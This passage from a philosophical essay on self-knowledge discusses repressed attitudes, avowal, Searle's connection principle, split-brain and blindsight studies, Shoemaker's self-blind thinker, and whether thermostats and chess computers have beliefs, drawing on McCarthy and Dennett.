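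Unlike a monkey, Ruth can tell us what she believes and wants, and we normally take her word for it. But her word doesn't settle whether she resents her brother. We can still say literally that she does, for the same sort of reason as with a dog that avoids whichever tree the cat climbed. A single state explains several different things she does, and it would presumably fade if she learned that her parents had set aside the same sum for her. If she were late only because her brother lives across town, "part of you resents him" would be a figure of speech at best.

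When we report that she resents her brother, we can refer to him by any description that fits him. If he is the tallest dentist in Leeds, she resents the tallest dentist in Leeds. But what she does depends on how she thinks of him, so she would probably be on time for an appointment with the tallest dentist in Leeds if she didn't realise he was her brother.

### Knowing about an attitude and avowing it

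The philosopher Richard Moran uses patients like Ruth to explain first-person authority. Part of resenting someone is believing that he did wrong. So Ruth would normally find out whether she resents her brother by thinking about what he did, just as Ann looks at the weather and not at herself. Moran calls this *transparency*, a term unrelated to transparent readings of reports. Transparency fails for Ruth because thinking about her brother leads her to conclude that he did nothing wrong, so she can learn of her resentment only from evidence about herself. Like Kate with her distrust, she can report her resentment but can't avow it.

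For Moran, better evidence would not solve her problem. He imagines somebody who knows all her own attitudes perfectly, instantly and with certainty, without inferring them, like a mind-reader reading her own mind, but who still can't avow them. If we convinced her that her brother had done nothing wrong, she could still say that she resented him, as calmly as if she were reporting someone else's attitude, because her view of what he did would have no bearing on what she said about her attitude to him.

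Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, explains that we are entitled to answer a question about our own belief by thinking about something else if we can assume that our reasons determine what we believe. Ann can assume that if the wet street convinces her that it is raining, she believes that it is. But Ruth can't assume that her reasons for acquitting her brother determine her attitude to him.

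Jane Heal objected that factors beyond our control form much of our minds. Moran agrees that we reach few of our beliefs by deliberating. When he looks round his kitchen, he can't choose what to believe is there. But if he knew he was in an experiment and that what he saw would be unreal, he might not believe it was there. His account needs only this ordinary ability to adjust beliefs to the evidence. He also accepts that people can take responsibility for attitudes they can't avow. Ruth, for example, could set an alarm before she meets her brother, much as someone with a phobia might plan around it.

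Moran's account fits beliefs better than it fits fears and wants. Ann may be terrified of a spider she knows is harmless. She would deny that there is anything to be afraid of, but her "I'm scared of it!" expresses her fear as directly as a scream would. David Finkelstein therefore drops the requirement that people endorse what they avow. On his view, an attitude is conscious if the person can express it just by saying that she has it. Ruth expresses her resentment by turning up late, but not by saying "I suppose I resent him", which only states a conclusion. She is conscious *of* her resentment without being *consciously* resentful. *Expression and the Unconscious* (Feyaerts and Vanheule, 2017) also treats "unconsciously" as an adverb, and explains first-person authority by expression rather than by detection of one's own states.

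The difference matters if Ruth also wants her brother to fail. She might one day say, "It's awful, but I want him to fail", and mean it. She would then be speaking with authority about the want while disapproving of it and seeing no good reason for it. Finkelstein's account easily allows for this, so it seems better for wants. Moran's account still explains why it would be so odd for her to avow the *belief* that her brother wronged her while denying that he did.

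Both philosophers raise a problem for Seymour's criterion, which mentions knowledge as well as authority. In *Two Concepts of Belief*, Seymour says that authority takes more than representing oneself as having the belief, and he explains the further requirement as being in a position to recognise that one has the belief. After her analysis, Ruth is in that position. She knows what her attitude is, and she would accept our report as soon as she heard it. If knowledge or acceptance were enough, the report would be intentional, even though she has no more authority over her resentment than her analyst has.

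If Winokur is right about what gives avowals their authority, a subject could have authority over an attitude without knowing that she has it. Seymour would do better to rely on authority alone, and to count a subject's acceptance of a report only when it isn't based on evidence about herself.

### Searle's connection principle

Seymour treats repressed wants and a child's tacit beliefs about grammar alike because we can report both materially. John Searle argued in 1990 that they are very different. According to his *connection principle*, an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. Ruth's resentment meets this condition, even if repression keeps it out of her consciousness for good. Searle thinks nobody could become conscious of following the rules of grammar that linguists posit, so he considers reports that a child believes them to be as-if attributions,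 useful but not literally true.

His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A belief or want presents its object in one way and not another, which Searle calls its *aspectual shape*. Somebody can want water without wanting H2O, although water is H2O.
2. Facts about behaviour and the brain, described from the outside, never fully settle what aspectual shape a state has.
3. While a state is unconscious, there is nothing more to it than facts about the brain.
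4. So an unconscious state has an aspectual shape only in the sense that it can cause a conscious state that has one.
5. So if a state could not become conscious, it is not a belief or want at all.

*The ontology of aspectual shape* (Kurthen and Linke 2010) likewise traces the principle to the claim that no third-person vocabulary, such as that of neurophysiology, can explain aspectual shape. This resembles Davidson's point that nothing a dog does will show whether it thinks of the oak as the oldest tree in sight. In both cases, though, behaviour reveals more than one might expect. Ruth's punctuality at the dentist's, for example, would be good evidence that she resents the man as her brother and not as a dentist. Searle can reply that such evidence always leaves some possibilities open.

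The fourth step is harder to defend. Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, objects that being potentially conscious does not preserve a state's aspectual shape the way being conscious does. An unlit match gives no light, even though someone could light it. By the same reasoning, Ruth's resentment has no aspectual shape until she becomes conscious of it, and Searle holds that a state without an aspectual shape isn't mental.

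The same step makes it difficult to explain what Ruth does. We say that she is late *because* she resents her brother for getting what should have been hers. But if her unconscious state consists only of facts about her brain, and those facts include no aspectual shape, it is unclear how the resentment, rather than some nerve cells, could make her late. Prata, in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, argues that Searle's reasons for tying the mind to consciousness are incompatible with unconscious mental causes. This seems the most serious objection, because we credit people with unconscious attitudes mainly to explain what they do.

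Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, ask what Searle means when he says that an unconscious mental state "could" become conscious. They conclude that he has to mean the very same state could become conscious without any change in the laws of nature. If he means only that we can imagine it becoming conscious, hardly anybody need disagree. We can imagine a pill that lets people introspect the rules of their grammar, and linguists who believe in unconscious rules needn't object to that. He also can't mean that somebody could have a conscious thought with the same content, since linguists have conscious thoughts about grammar all the time.

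But becoming conscious usually changes what a state does, and what a state does helps determine what kind of state it is. A person with a word on the tip of her tongue can often guess its first letter and number of syllables. When she finds the word, she can say it. Her unconscious state may have become conscious, or a different state may have replaced it. Fodor and Lepore compare a whisper with a shout. The two can have the same content, but perhaps a particular whisper could never have been a shout. They admit that their objection is technical and that they don't know how to answer such questions, but they point out that Searle's principle requires an answer.

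The word "conscious" is at least as problematic. Ruth knows about her resentment, so in one sense it is conscious. In that sense, a linguist who has studied the evidence is also conscious of the rules she follows, and the principle doesn't exclude them. If instead a state is conscious only if the subject can avow it, as Finkelstein's view implies, then the linguist's rules are unconscious, as Searle wants. But the principle would then also exclude all the beliefs of dogs, and Searle accepts that dogs have beliefs. Nothing in his argument about aspectual shape shows that beliefs must be avowable.

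We don't need the principle to explain why Ruth's resentment looks more mental than the rules of grammar. Her resentment affects her diary, her memory and her dreams, and it would affect other things if she wanted something else. The rules seem only to help her produce and understand sentences. By the standard Starzak and Newen applied to plovers, this difference makes a report that she *believes* the rules less literal, whether or not she could become conscious of them.

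### Dispositions and commitments

Akeel Bilgrami agrees with Searle that some attitudes can't be cut off from consciousness, but he disagrees about which ones. He distinguishes beliefs and desires that are *dispositions*, or tendencies to behave and think in certain ways, from those that are *commitments*. Someone committed to a belief ought to accept what follows from it, and she must be ready to accept criticism and try to do better when she fails. According to Bilgrami, we can have dispositions without knowing about them, but not commitments. Ruth can't be ready to accept criticism for falling short of a commitment she doesn't know she has.

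On Bilgrami's view, Ruth is committed to the belief that her brother did nothing wrong, but disposed to treat him as if he had. Her analyst has told her about the disposition. She could acquire the matching commitment only by coming to hold her brother responsible, and then she could avow it. Bilgrami's claim is therefore narrower than Shoemaker's, which isn't limited to commitments.

Seymour distinguishes material from intentional reports, while Bilgrami distinguishes two kinds of state, dispositions and commitments. We therefore can't simply say that material reports describe dispositions and intentional reports describe commitments. Moran raises a problem for views of Bilgrami's kind. Georges Rey had suggested that the attitudes we avow and the attitudes that explain our behaviour are different things with the same name, as "jade" names two different stones. Moran replies that there would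 then be no conflict in Ruth, because her two attitudes towards her brother would be of different sorts, and each would be all right in its own way.

Bilgrami can explain, as Rey cannot, why Ruth's disposition conflicts with her commitment. It makes her fall short of the commitment, much as someone who promises to be punctual falls short of the promise by arriving late. But his account secures our authority only over our commitments, not over our dispositions. Suppose a manager sincerely says that men and women are equally capable, accepts criticism whenever a colleague looks at his record, and hires only men. Bilgrami can say that the manager is right about his commitment. But a job applicant would want to know what the manager believes in the dispositional sense, and he is a poor authority on that.

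### Invented reasons

Ruth is an imaginary patient, but psychologists have found real people giving sincere but false explanations of what they do. The best-known examples are people whose surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of their brain to treat severe epilepsy. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech, and each hemisphere receives what the eyes see on the opposite side. Peters (2014), in *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions*, describes an experiment by Michael Gazzaniga in which the instruction "walk" appeared only to the right hemisphere of a patient called Joe. Joe got up and left the van where the experiment was taking place. When someone asked why, he said he was going to the house to get a Coke.

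In another test, described in 1978, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left hemisphere of a patient known as P.S. and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. When he chose matching pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The choice of the shovel supports a material report better than the walk does. Walking when told to is weak evidence of a belief, although understanding the word takes more than an ant has. To choose the shovel, P.S. had to connect it with the snow in the picture, and he would presumably have chosen something else if he had seen a beach. We can reasonably say that he chose it because he took the picture to show snow, although he could not tell us so. It is less clear that he, as a whole person, took it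 to show snow, since perhaps only one of his hemispheres did.

These stories come from very few patients, and not everyone with a split brain fits the textbook description. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported tests of two patients who could indicate, in words or with either hand, where something had appeared on either side of their visual field, and often what it was. But they could not compare things on the left with things on the right. In such patients, we can't safely assume that the half of the brain that controls speech has no access to visual information from the other half.

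Peter Carruthers concludes from cases like Joe's that we know our sensations, feelings and mental images directly, but discover our judgements, intentions and decisions by quickly and unconsciously interpreting ourselves, with the same mental equipment we use on other people. He argues that even silently telling yourself "I'll stop smoking" isn't a decision, because it leads to nothing unless you have also decided to do what you said. Carruthers also relies on two experiments that Peters reports. In a 1992 experiment, people could not tell finger movements they had decided to make from movements the experimenters caused by stimulating their brains. In a 1999 experiment, Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley got people to claim they had intended something they hadn't done, by making them think about it shortly before it happened.

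Peters thinks some patients are a problem for this theory. People with *anarchic hand syndrome* have a hand that carries out complicated actions against their will. One woman was at dinner with her parents when her left hand put leftover fish bones into her mouth and later grabbed her brother's ice cream, while she begged it to stop embarrassing her. Such patients don't invent intentions to explain what the hand does. People with *utilisation behaviour* also act inappropriately on whatever is in front of them, for example by brushing their teeth in a doctor's office because they see a toothbrush, but they find nothing odd about it. Carruthers could say that the ability to interpret oneself is intact in the first condition and damaged in the second. But one patient had an anarchic left hand and utilisation behaviour in his right, and only the left one bothered him. Carruthers could still suggest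 that the two hands gave the patient different feelings to interpret. One patient can't settle the matter, but his case shows that people don't automatically make up an intention for whatever their bodies do.

The movement of her hand towards the ice cream is weak evidence that the woman at dinner materially wanted it. The movement didn't fit with everything else she wanted, and as far as we know it didn't draw on her beliefs about how to get ice cream. Her pleading with the hand is better evidence of what she wanted.

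Even if Carruthers is right, Ann and Ruth differ. Ann might become aware of her belief about the rain by interpreting herself, but she would still lose the belief if she learned that somebody had hosed down the street. Her reasons determine what she believes, which is all Moran's account of authority requires. Ruth's reasons for thinking well of her brother do not change her resentment.

Most people with intact brains also explain themselves badly at times. In a study by Nisbett and Wilson, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the experimenters asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as an observer would,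 by thinking of a plausible cause.

Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned this conclusion in 2014. The shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right, and may have preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the last. If so, they were telling the truth when they said they were judging by quality, and position mattered only because it affected which pair they looked at last. In any case, we have no reason to say that they unconsciously *believed* that stockings on the right are better, because the position of the stockings could affect their judgment without their having any belief about it.

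In a 2005 experiment that Peters also describes, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then secretly switched some of the photographs and asked people to explain their choices. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the switches, and many explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. This suggests that people often don't know which features attracted them, and that a mild preference for one face is easy to lose track of. But when they first chose a face, they were presumably right that they liked it better, so the experiment doesn't reveal a hidden preference that they could not avow.

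### Blindsight

Damage to the visual part of the brain can leave people blind in part of their visual field. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, D.B., who said he saw nothing on his left after an operation. When they persuaded him to guess, he could point to lights there and tell horizontal lines from vertical ones. The results surprised him, because he thought he had only been guessing. Weiskrantz called this ability *blindsight*.

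Another patient, G.Y., took part in a betting experiment that Navindra Persaud and colleagues published in 2007. He made 200 decisions about things in his blind field and bet a larger or smaller sum on each. He was right about 70% of the time but placed the larger bet on only about half of his correct answers. A monkey that declines a memory test when its memory is poor seems to make better use of the information it has than G.Y. did. However, a cautious person who is only slightly confident might also bet low, so the experiment doesn't prove that G.Y. was unaware of what he saw.

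Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that blindsight is weak and abnormal *conscious* vision. If you think you may have heard the phone but aren't sure, you might say no when someone asks whether it rang. But if someone insists that it rang and asks when, you may well give the right time. Patients with blindsight could be cautious in the same way, saying that they see nothing when they see something very faint. A 2008 study by Morten Overgaard and colleagues supports this. Their patient seemed to have blindsight when she could answer only "seen" or "not seen". When she could choose from four levels of clarity, her accuracy rose with the clarity she reported.

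Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found evidence on the other side in 1997, when they compared G.Y. with people with normal sight who were looking at very faint patterns. G.Y. did much better when he had to choose between two options than when he had to say whether anything was there, even after they allowed for caution in his answers. The people with normal sight showed no such gap. Phillips disputes what this comparison shows. Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau replied that some patients do have a little awareness, but that it can be much poorer than their ability to tell things apart.

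Neither side gives a good example of a belief that its owner doesn't know about. If Phillips is right, D.B. faintly saw the lights but was unsure of himself, and could have said so if asked in the right way. If Phillips is wrong, D.B.'s brain processed information about the lights, but he hardly used it until the experimenters made him guess. A thirsty patient with blindsight doesn't reach for a glass of water in his blind field, even if he could guess that it is there. Ruth's resentment of her brother, by contrast, makes her late without anyone prompting her to guess how she feels.

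## A rational person with no access to her own beliefs

Ruth has no direct access to her resentment, but she can tell us what she thinks about most things without studying her own behaviour. Sydney Shoemaker asked whether somebody could have no direct access to any of her beliefs. In *On knowing one's own mind* (1988), he imagines a man called George who is as intelligent and rational as anyone else and understands what beliefs are. But George can find out what he believes only in the ways other people could, for example by watching what he does. Shoemaker calls such a person *self-blind* and argues that there could not be one.

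If George were possible, "George believes that it is raining" could be literally true for the same reason that "Ann believes that it is raining" is. The wet street put him in a state that makes him reach for an umbrella. If the mayor lives on that street, we could also report materially that George believes the mayor's street is wet, even if he knows nothing about the mayor. But saying that he *knows* what he believes might be only a figure of speech.

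Shoemaker argues against the idea that we know our minds by a kind of inner sense. In *Self-knowledge and "inner sense." Lecture II* (1996), he describes a view on which our mental states are as independent of our knowing about them as physical things are of our seeing them. He also rejects the opposite view, that we can't be in a mental state without knowing it. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, quoted in MIT's seminar notes (2015), propose a mechanism that would work rather like an inner sense. It copies a belief such as "it is raining", puts "I believe that" in front, and stores the result as a new belief. If we know our beliefs by such a mechanism, it could presumably break down and leave a person's reason intact, as blindness does.

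### "It's raining, but I don't believe it"

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining", although the sentence could easily be true. It often rains without Ann's believing it, and Jay can point this out without any absurdity. This is known as Moore's paradox. Shoemaker uses it to argue roughly as follows:

1. George is rational and understands the word "believe", so he sees that it would be absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe it".
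2. He therefore avoids saying such things.
3. He also sees that he should answer "Do you believe that it is raining?" in the same way as "Is it raining?"
4. So nothing he says or does gives away that he is self-blind.
5. If self-blind people behave just like everyone else, we can't be sure that we aren't all self-blind.
6. That is absurd, so nobody could be self-blind.

The third step is familiar from Evans's question about the world war. But George has to do more than answer questions, because people also volunteer remarks about what they believe. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, gives the example of someone who has lost his keys and has only a hunch about where they are. He says "I believe the keys are in my office" to make a guarded claim about the keys, and George could do the same. According to the University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge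 and inner sense'* (2004), Shoemaker adds that George has practical reasons to talk about his beliefs. If George is about to act on the assumption that a bridge is closed, he knows he will act just like someone who believes it is closed. He says "I believe the bridge is closed" because hearing this may help his companions.

If Shoemaker is right, any functional system that has beliefs, enough rationality and the concept of belief gets self-knowledge without any further faculty. The argument doesn't require George to be human, so it would apply to a machine that met these conditions. Shoemaker also suggests that a single brain state might be both Ann's belief that it is raining and her belief that she believes it. It would be the first because of its connections with what she sees and with her taking an umbrella, and the second because of further connections, presumably with her concept of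 belief.

In *Self-Intimation and Second-Order Belief*, first published in 2009, Shoemaker limits his claim about self-knowledge to beliefs that are *available*, meaning that the subject is ready to assent to them, reason from them and act on them. Ruth isn't a counterexample, because she isn't ready to assent to the thought that her brother wronged her.

The first version of Kate's story, where she wrongly believes that she distrusts her mother, is more of a problem for Shoemaker. According to MIT's *Rationalism* (2015), he thinks that a person can't falsely believe that she believes something, and that apparent cases actually involve contradictory beliefs. He would have to say that Kate, who trusts her mother, also has a weaker belief that her mother is unreliable. But we have no reason to think she does, apart from the therapist's mistake.

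### George and the wet cat

Shoemaker considers the objection that George's evidence might mislead him, and Byrne and Paul (2015) give an example in *Shoemaker on self-blindness*. Suppose George sees the cat come in soaking wet and hears a forecast of rain. He then notices that he is leaving without an umbrella, carrying important papers that the rain would ruin. The cat and the forecast are good evidence that it is raining. But if George saw somebody else go out like that, he would conclude that she didn't believe it was raining, and he has to judge himself by the same evidence. So it will seem to him that it is raining and that he doesn't believe it. He knows not to say so, but he will be puzzled, as Ann never would be.

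Shoemaker replies that George has left out the evidence he has about the weather, which is also evidence about what he believes about the weather. Someone who has seen the wet cat and heard the forecast probably does believe that it is raining, and may just not know where his umbrella is. Byrne and Paul answer that to have this evidence, George must at least believe that the cat came in wet. If he can include that belief among the facts about himself, he already knows one of his own beliefs, which Shoemaker isn't entitled to assume.

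But George might know about this belief as an observer would. He remembers standing in front of the cat with his eyes open, and he heard himself say, "Poor thing, you're soaked!" Amy Kind makes a more general objection of this kind in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003). She argues that Shoemaker ignores third-person evidence that a self-blind person would have, and confuses self-knowledge with introspective awareness. George is self-blind if he lacks introspective awareness of his beliefs, but he can still know what he believes without it. So the better George is at working out his beliefs from what he hears himself say, the less his normal behaviour shows that he isn't self-blind.

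### Has George only learned to fake it?

Byrne and Paul raise the more basic worry that Shoemaker may only have described a good way to fake self-knowledge, even if George behaves exactly like someone who has it. For George, "I believe that it's raining" might just be a longer way of saying "It's raining". Shoemaker is tempted to say that if everything is *as if* a creature knows its beliefs, then it does know them. But we have seen people explain themselves confidently and wrongly, as P.S. did when he chose the shovel, and we habitually take people's word about themselves.

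Parrott denies that Shoemaker is relying on behaviour alone. He reads Shoemaker as arguing that George's rationality takes him from what he thinks is true to saying that he believes it. I think this makes the faking story hard to defend. A tourist can say "I believe" from a phrasebook without knowing anything about his beliefs, but George understands the word "believe". He can see that his rule works because people who take it to be raining believe that it is raining. If he sincerely answers "yes" when we ask whether he believes it, it would be strange for him not to accept his own answer.

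Even so, we might not know our beliefs in the way George does. Byrne and Paul compare him with people who have red-green colour blindness, who use different cues to apply the words "red" and "green" so well that nobody discovered the condition until 1798. Even if they learned to pass every test, the rest of us would still have colour vision. Similarly, we might have an inner sense and keep George's reasoning as a backup. An inner sense might be quicker than reasoning, which could answer the objection that evolution would hardly have given us one we didn't need. So the argument shows at most that a rational person could manage without an inner sense, not that people have none.

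### How the weather can tell Ann what she believes

George's rule is puzzling because rain isn't evidence that anyone believes anything, yet Ann can learn what she believes by looking out of the window. Neta's *The Puzzle of Transparency* begins from Evans's remark for this reason. Alex Byrne answers that Ann infers "I believe that it is raining" from "it is raining". The same inference about Jay would be a bad one. But Ann can use "it is raining" as a premise only if she believes it, so her conclusion will be true even if she has mistaken a hosepipe for rain.

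If Byrne is right, looking to the world may itself be the access to his beliefs that George was meant to lack. Once he follows his rule and believes his own answers, he knows his beliefs in a way that nobody else can. Shoemaker could welcome this, since George then isn't self-blind. But George then has a special method, and we can reasonably call the ability to use it a faculty. It resembles Nichols and Stich's mechanism, which also starts from "it is raining" and adds "I believe that", and differs mainly in that George understands why the step is safe.

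George's authority also depends on which method he uses. If he looks at the weather, his answer expresses his view of the weather and would change with it, so he can avow his belief as Ann does. If he has to listen to himself talk, he can only report his beliefs, as Ruth reports her resentment. His behaviour would look the same in both cases, but an intentional report of his belief would be true only in the first.

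Peacocke (2018), in *Knowing Yourself is Something You Do*, thinks that accounts like those of Evans and Byrne explain how Ann knows *what* she believes but not how she knows that she *believes* it, as opposed to imagining or hoping it. In one of Peacocke's examples, the thought "my son will never be good at math" pops into a parent's head, and the parent wonders whether it was a belief or just a passing idea. Looking at the son's homework might settle what to believe now, but not what the thought was. Peacocke answers that we can judge intentionally, and that when we do, we know that we are judging, much as Anscombe's teacher knows what she is writing. Nico Silins, whose view Gregory (2024) discusses in *Speaking Sense*, holds that consciously judging that it is raining already justifies Ann in saying that she believes it.

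### Would the argument work for wants and intentions?

Shoemaker thinks that similar arguments apply to other attitudes, but wants don't seem to fit. MIT's *Rationalism* includes the sentence "It's most desirable that I go for a run, but I don't want to", which many people could truthfully say. So George couldn't find out whether he wants to run by considering whether running is desirable, and he might well reveal that he has no access to his own wants.

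Intentions are closer to beliefs. Ann can answer "Do you intend to go?" by deciding whether to go, and Peacocke thinks this gives her the same kind of self-knowledge that she gets about her beliefs by looking at the weather. But Peacocke examines five kinds of candidate sentence about intention and finds none that is absurd in quite the way Moore's is. "I'll be there, but I don't intend to be there" sounds odd, but a man the police are taking to court could say it sensibly. George might therefore know his intentions by making decisions, but Moore's paradox wouldn't explain why he has to know them.

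In a separate argument about action, Shoemaker imagines somebody who carries out a complicated plan while protesting that she has no idea what she is doing. He thinks we would conclude either that there was no plan or that it belonged to another agent in the same body. That fits the woman whose hand stole her brother's ice cream. But as the Notre Dame guide points out, we could imagine a person who says nothing at the time and professes ignorance only afterwards.

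### Is it belief or rationality?

Shoemaker also argues that a rational person needs self-knowledge to keep her beliefs consistent. If two of them conflict, she has to know that she has them in order to decide which to give up. One objection is that she could give one up automatically, as when the dog hears the cat in the maple and leaves the oak. The reply in MIT's notes is that a person may also deliberately work to resolve a conflict, which makes sense only if she knows that her beliefs conflict. I'm not sure she has to know this. If Ann's ticket lists her train at noon and the timetable lists it at one, she can phone the station because the two times can't both be right, and she needn't think about her beliefs to do so.

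Parrott has a better argument for the same conclusion. Suppose someone notices that she keeps checking her locks and looking over her shoulder, and concludes that she believes her neighbourhood is unsafe. Her evidence is about her own behaviour, and she could have it without there being any reason to think the neighbourhood unsafe. But a rational person who says that she believes something takes the belief to depend on reasons for thinking it true. So if she can ascribe beliefs to herself at all, she needs a way of knowing them that doesn't rest on observing herself.

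On Parrott's view, then, *rationality* rules out self-blindness, but having a belief is still distinct from knowing that one has it. The Notre Dame guide illustrates the point with an example. A human being who is short-lived by our standards necessarily lives for less than 120 years, but because of what we mean by "short-lived", not because of what it is to be human. Similarly, if everyone who is rational and has the concept of belief knows her beliefs, this may be because of what rationality or the concept requires.

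It is also unclear how rational a person has to be. Declan Smithies argues that *ideally* rational thinkers know all their beliefs, but allows that people with human limitations may reasonably be wrong about theirs. A contributor to the *Book Symposium* (2021) on his work doubts that this tells us much about thinkers like us.

### Do people and dogs believe in the same sense?

Matthew Boyle disagrees with Parrott. He thinks that, for a rational person, believing something and believing that one believes it are one state that we can conceive of in two ways. Eric Marcus reaches a similar view. He argues that anyone who believes that it is raining can honestly assert it, and can then also say that she believes it without needing evidence about herself. She can act in light of having this belief, and Marcus thinks this ability is enough for her to know that she has it.

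A dog can do none of this. Boyle rejects the idea that a human mind is an animal mind with the power of reason added, though he doesn't conclude that dogs have no minds. He thinks reason changes what it is to believe something, so human and animal beliefs differ in kind. If he is right, we can't assume that a material report means the same thing when it is about Ann as when it is about a dog, even if we use the same words.

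This view has trouble with people who don't know their own minds. Before her therapist's correct diagnosis, Kate believed that her mother was unreliable but didn't know that she believed it. Boyle and Marcus could say that this wasn't a belief of the rational sort, or that in some sense she knew about it all along. Parrott thinks that we can explain ignorance and error more easily if beliefs and self-knowledge are distinct. Winokur sides with those who think self-knowledge is built into our attitudes, but only for agents who meet certain background conditions, so other creatures could have attitudes without self-knowledge.

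Children count against the idea that there are two kinds of belief. A two-year-old who thinks the ball is under the bed looks for it there. A few years later she understands what beliefs are, can say that she has this one, and can wonder whether it is wrong. But she still looks under the bed for the same reason, and she still stops looking if she sees the ball on a chair. Her belief explains the same behavior at both ages, even if, as Boyle could say, her new ability changes all her beliefs, including simple ones like this. One notion of belief therefore seems to cover the child at both ages, and the dog as well.

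## Thermostats and chess computers

If one notion of belief covers adults, toddlers and dogs, it might cover some machines too. We say that a thermostat thinks the room is too cold, and that a chess program wants to swap queens. These reports may only be figures of speech, but if they are literally true, they are material reports, because neither machine knows that it believes or wants anything.

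In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy claimed that even a thermostat can have beliefs. Searle asked him which beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy said it had three: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold, and that it was just right. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints the passage in which Searle tells this story as his favourite example of an exaggerated claim about computers.

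McCarthy admitted that he was partly trying to provoke people, but he also had a theory that we may ascribe beliefs to a machine when doing so gives us the same sort of information about the machine as it would about a person. He preferred to ascribe only as many beliefs as were needed to account for what the machine does. So he credited the thermostat with the goal that the room should be OK, but not with any opinion about the weather, the battle of Waterloo or its own beliefs.

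The thermostat has many more beliefs on Seymour's 1992 test, which says that a subject believes whatever would have to be true for its actions to get it what it wants. Suppose Ann sets her thermostat to 20 degrees, the room is at 17, and the thermostat turns on the heating. If the thermostat wants the room at 20, turning on the heating will help only if the room is too cold, the boiler has fuel and the valves work. On this test, then, the thermostat believes all three things.

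A stuck valve in McCarthy's house made it too hot upstairs. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken. One of the controllers had sent a signal to turn off the hot water, but the valve had not moved. On Seymour's test, the controller falsely believed that the valve worked. It seems more sensible to say that it had no beliefs about the valve, because it would have sent the same signal whatever state the valve was in. The repaired test also gives this answer, since nothing in the controller responded to signs that the valve was working.

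Both versions of the test assume that we already know what the thermostat wants. Suppose an electrician wires one backwards, so that it heats the room above 20 degrees and lets it cool below 20. We could say it wants the room at 20 and mistakes heat for cold, or that it wants the room as far from 20 as possible and makes no mistake. Nothing it does will show which description is right. We call it faulty because the people who made and bought it wanted a comfortable room. But then they are the ones who want something, and "the thermostat wants it warmer" is just a way of saying what Ann set it to do.

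We have more evidence for attributing desires to an animal than to a thermostat. A rat needs food regardless of what anyone else wants from it, and it can lose interest in one food and work for another. A thermostat doesn't benefit from a warm room, and somebody else chooses its setting.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, approached the question by asking how we predict what a thing will do. Someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its next move in three ways:

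1. From the *physical stance*, she works out what its circuits will do from their present state and the laws of physics. This would be hopelessly slow, although it is the right way to predict that the computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.
2. From the *design stance*, she follows its program step by step, assuming that it works as its designers intended.
3. From the *intentional stance*, she assumes that it is rational, and asks which move would be best given its information about the board and its goal of winning. ("Intentional" here has to do with states that are about something.)

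Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent's best hope was to treat the computer like a human player and predict, for example, that it won't take a knight because it can see that it would lose a rook. Such predictions don't always single out one move, but they usually rule out most of the legal ones.

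In 1971 Dennett said that we could call the chess computer's beliefs "belief-analogues" and still make exactly the same predictions. He did not claim that it really has beliefs. In *True Believers* (1981) he went further and argued that a system believes something if the belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to believing than this.

But the intentional stance seems to work for almost anything. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best. Dennett also considers a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern with these attitudes would stay put, and the lectern does. It even passes Seymour's 1992 test, since staying put gets it what it wants only if it is already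 at the centre. Dennett answers that the stance gives us no new predictions here, because we already knew what the lectern would do and made up the belief and the want to fit.

But how much the stance helps us seems to depend on how much else we know. An engineer who understands a thermostat can predict what it will do without the stance. Robert Nozick suggested that Martians might be so good at physics that they could predict people the same way, particle by particle. It would be strange if whether we have beliefs depended on how much physics an observer knew.

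Dennett replies that nobody has to use the intentional stance, but it is an objective fact that it would work if they did. In his example, a listener hears a woman's side of a phone call and learns that someone is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and buying wine on the way. The listener predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people in it, one holding a bottle. A Martian could predict the same thing by calculating everything that happens in between, including the driver braking at a junction to avoid a crash. But a Martian who knew only this would miss that the two people would probably have arrived with a bottle even if they had taken another road or stopped at another shop.

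### When a pattern is real

*Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) tries to explain what it means for such a pattern to be real. Dennett printed six frames of 900 dots each, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones and adding different amounts of random noise. We can describe any frame by listing the colour of every dot. If there isn't much noise, it is shorter to say "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots". In the noisiest frame, the list of exceptions is so long that this description is no shorter than the full list. Dennett holds that a pattern is real if some description of it is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

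He then imagines a chess computer in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are on. We could predict the whole grid perfectly by applying this rule repeatedly to trillions of cells. Or we could realise that the cells are playing chess, find the best move, and predict that the computer will make it. We would sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break it, but we would save an enormous amount of work.

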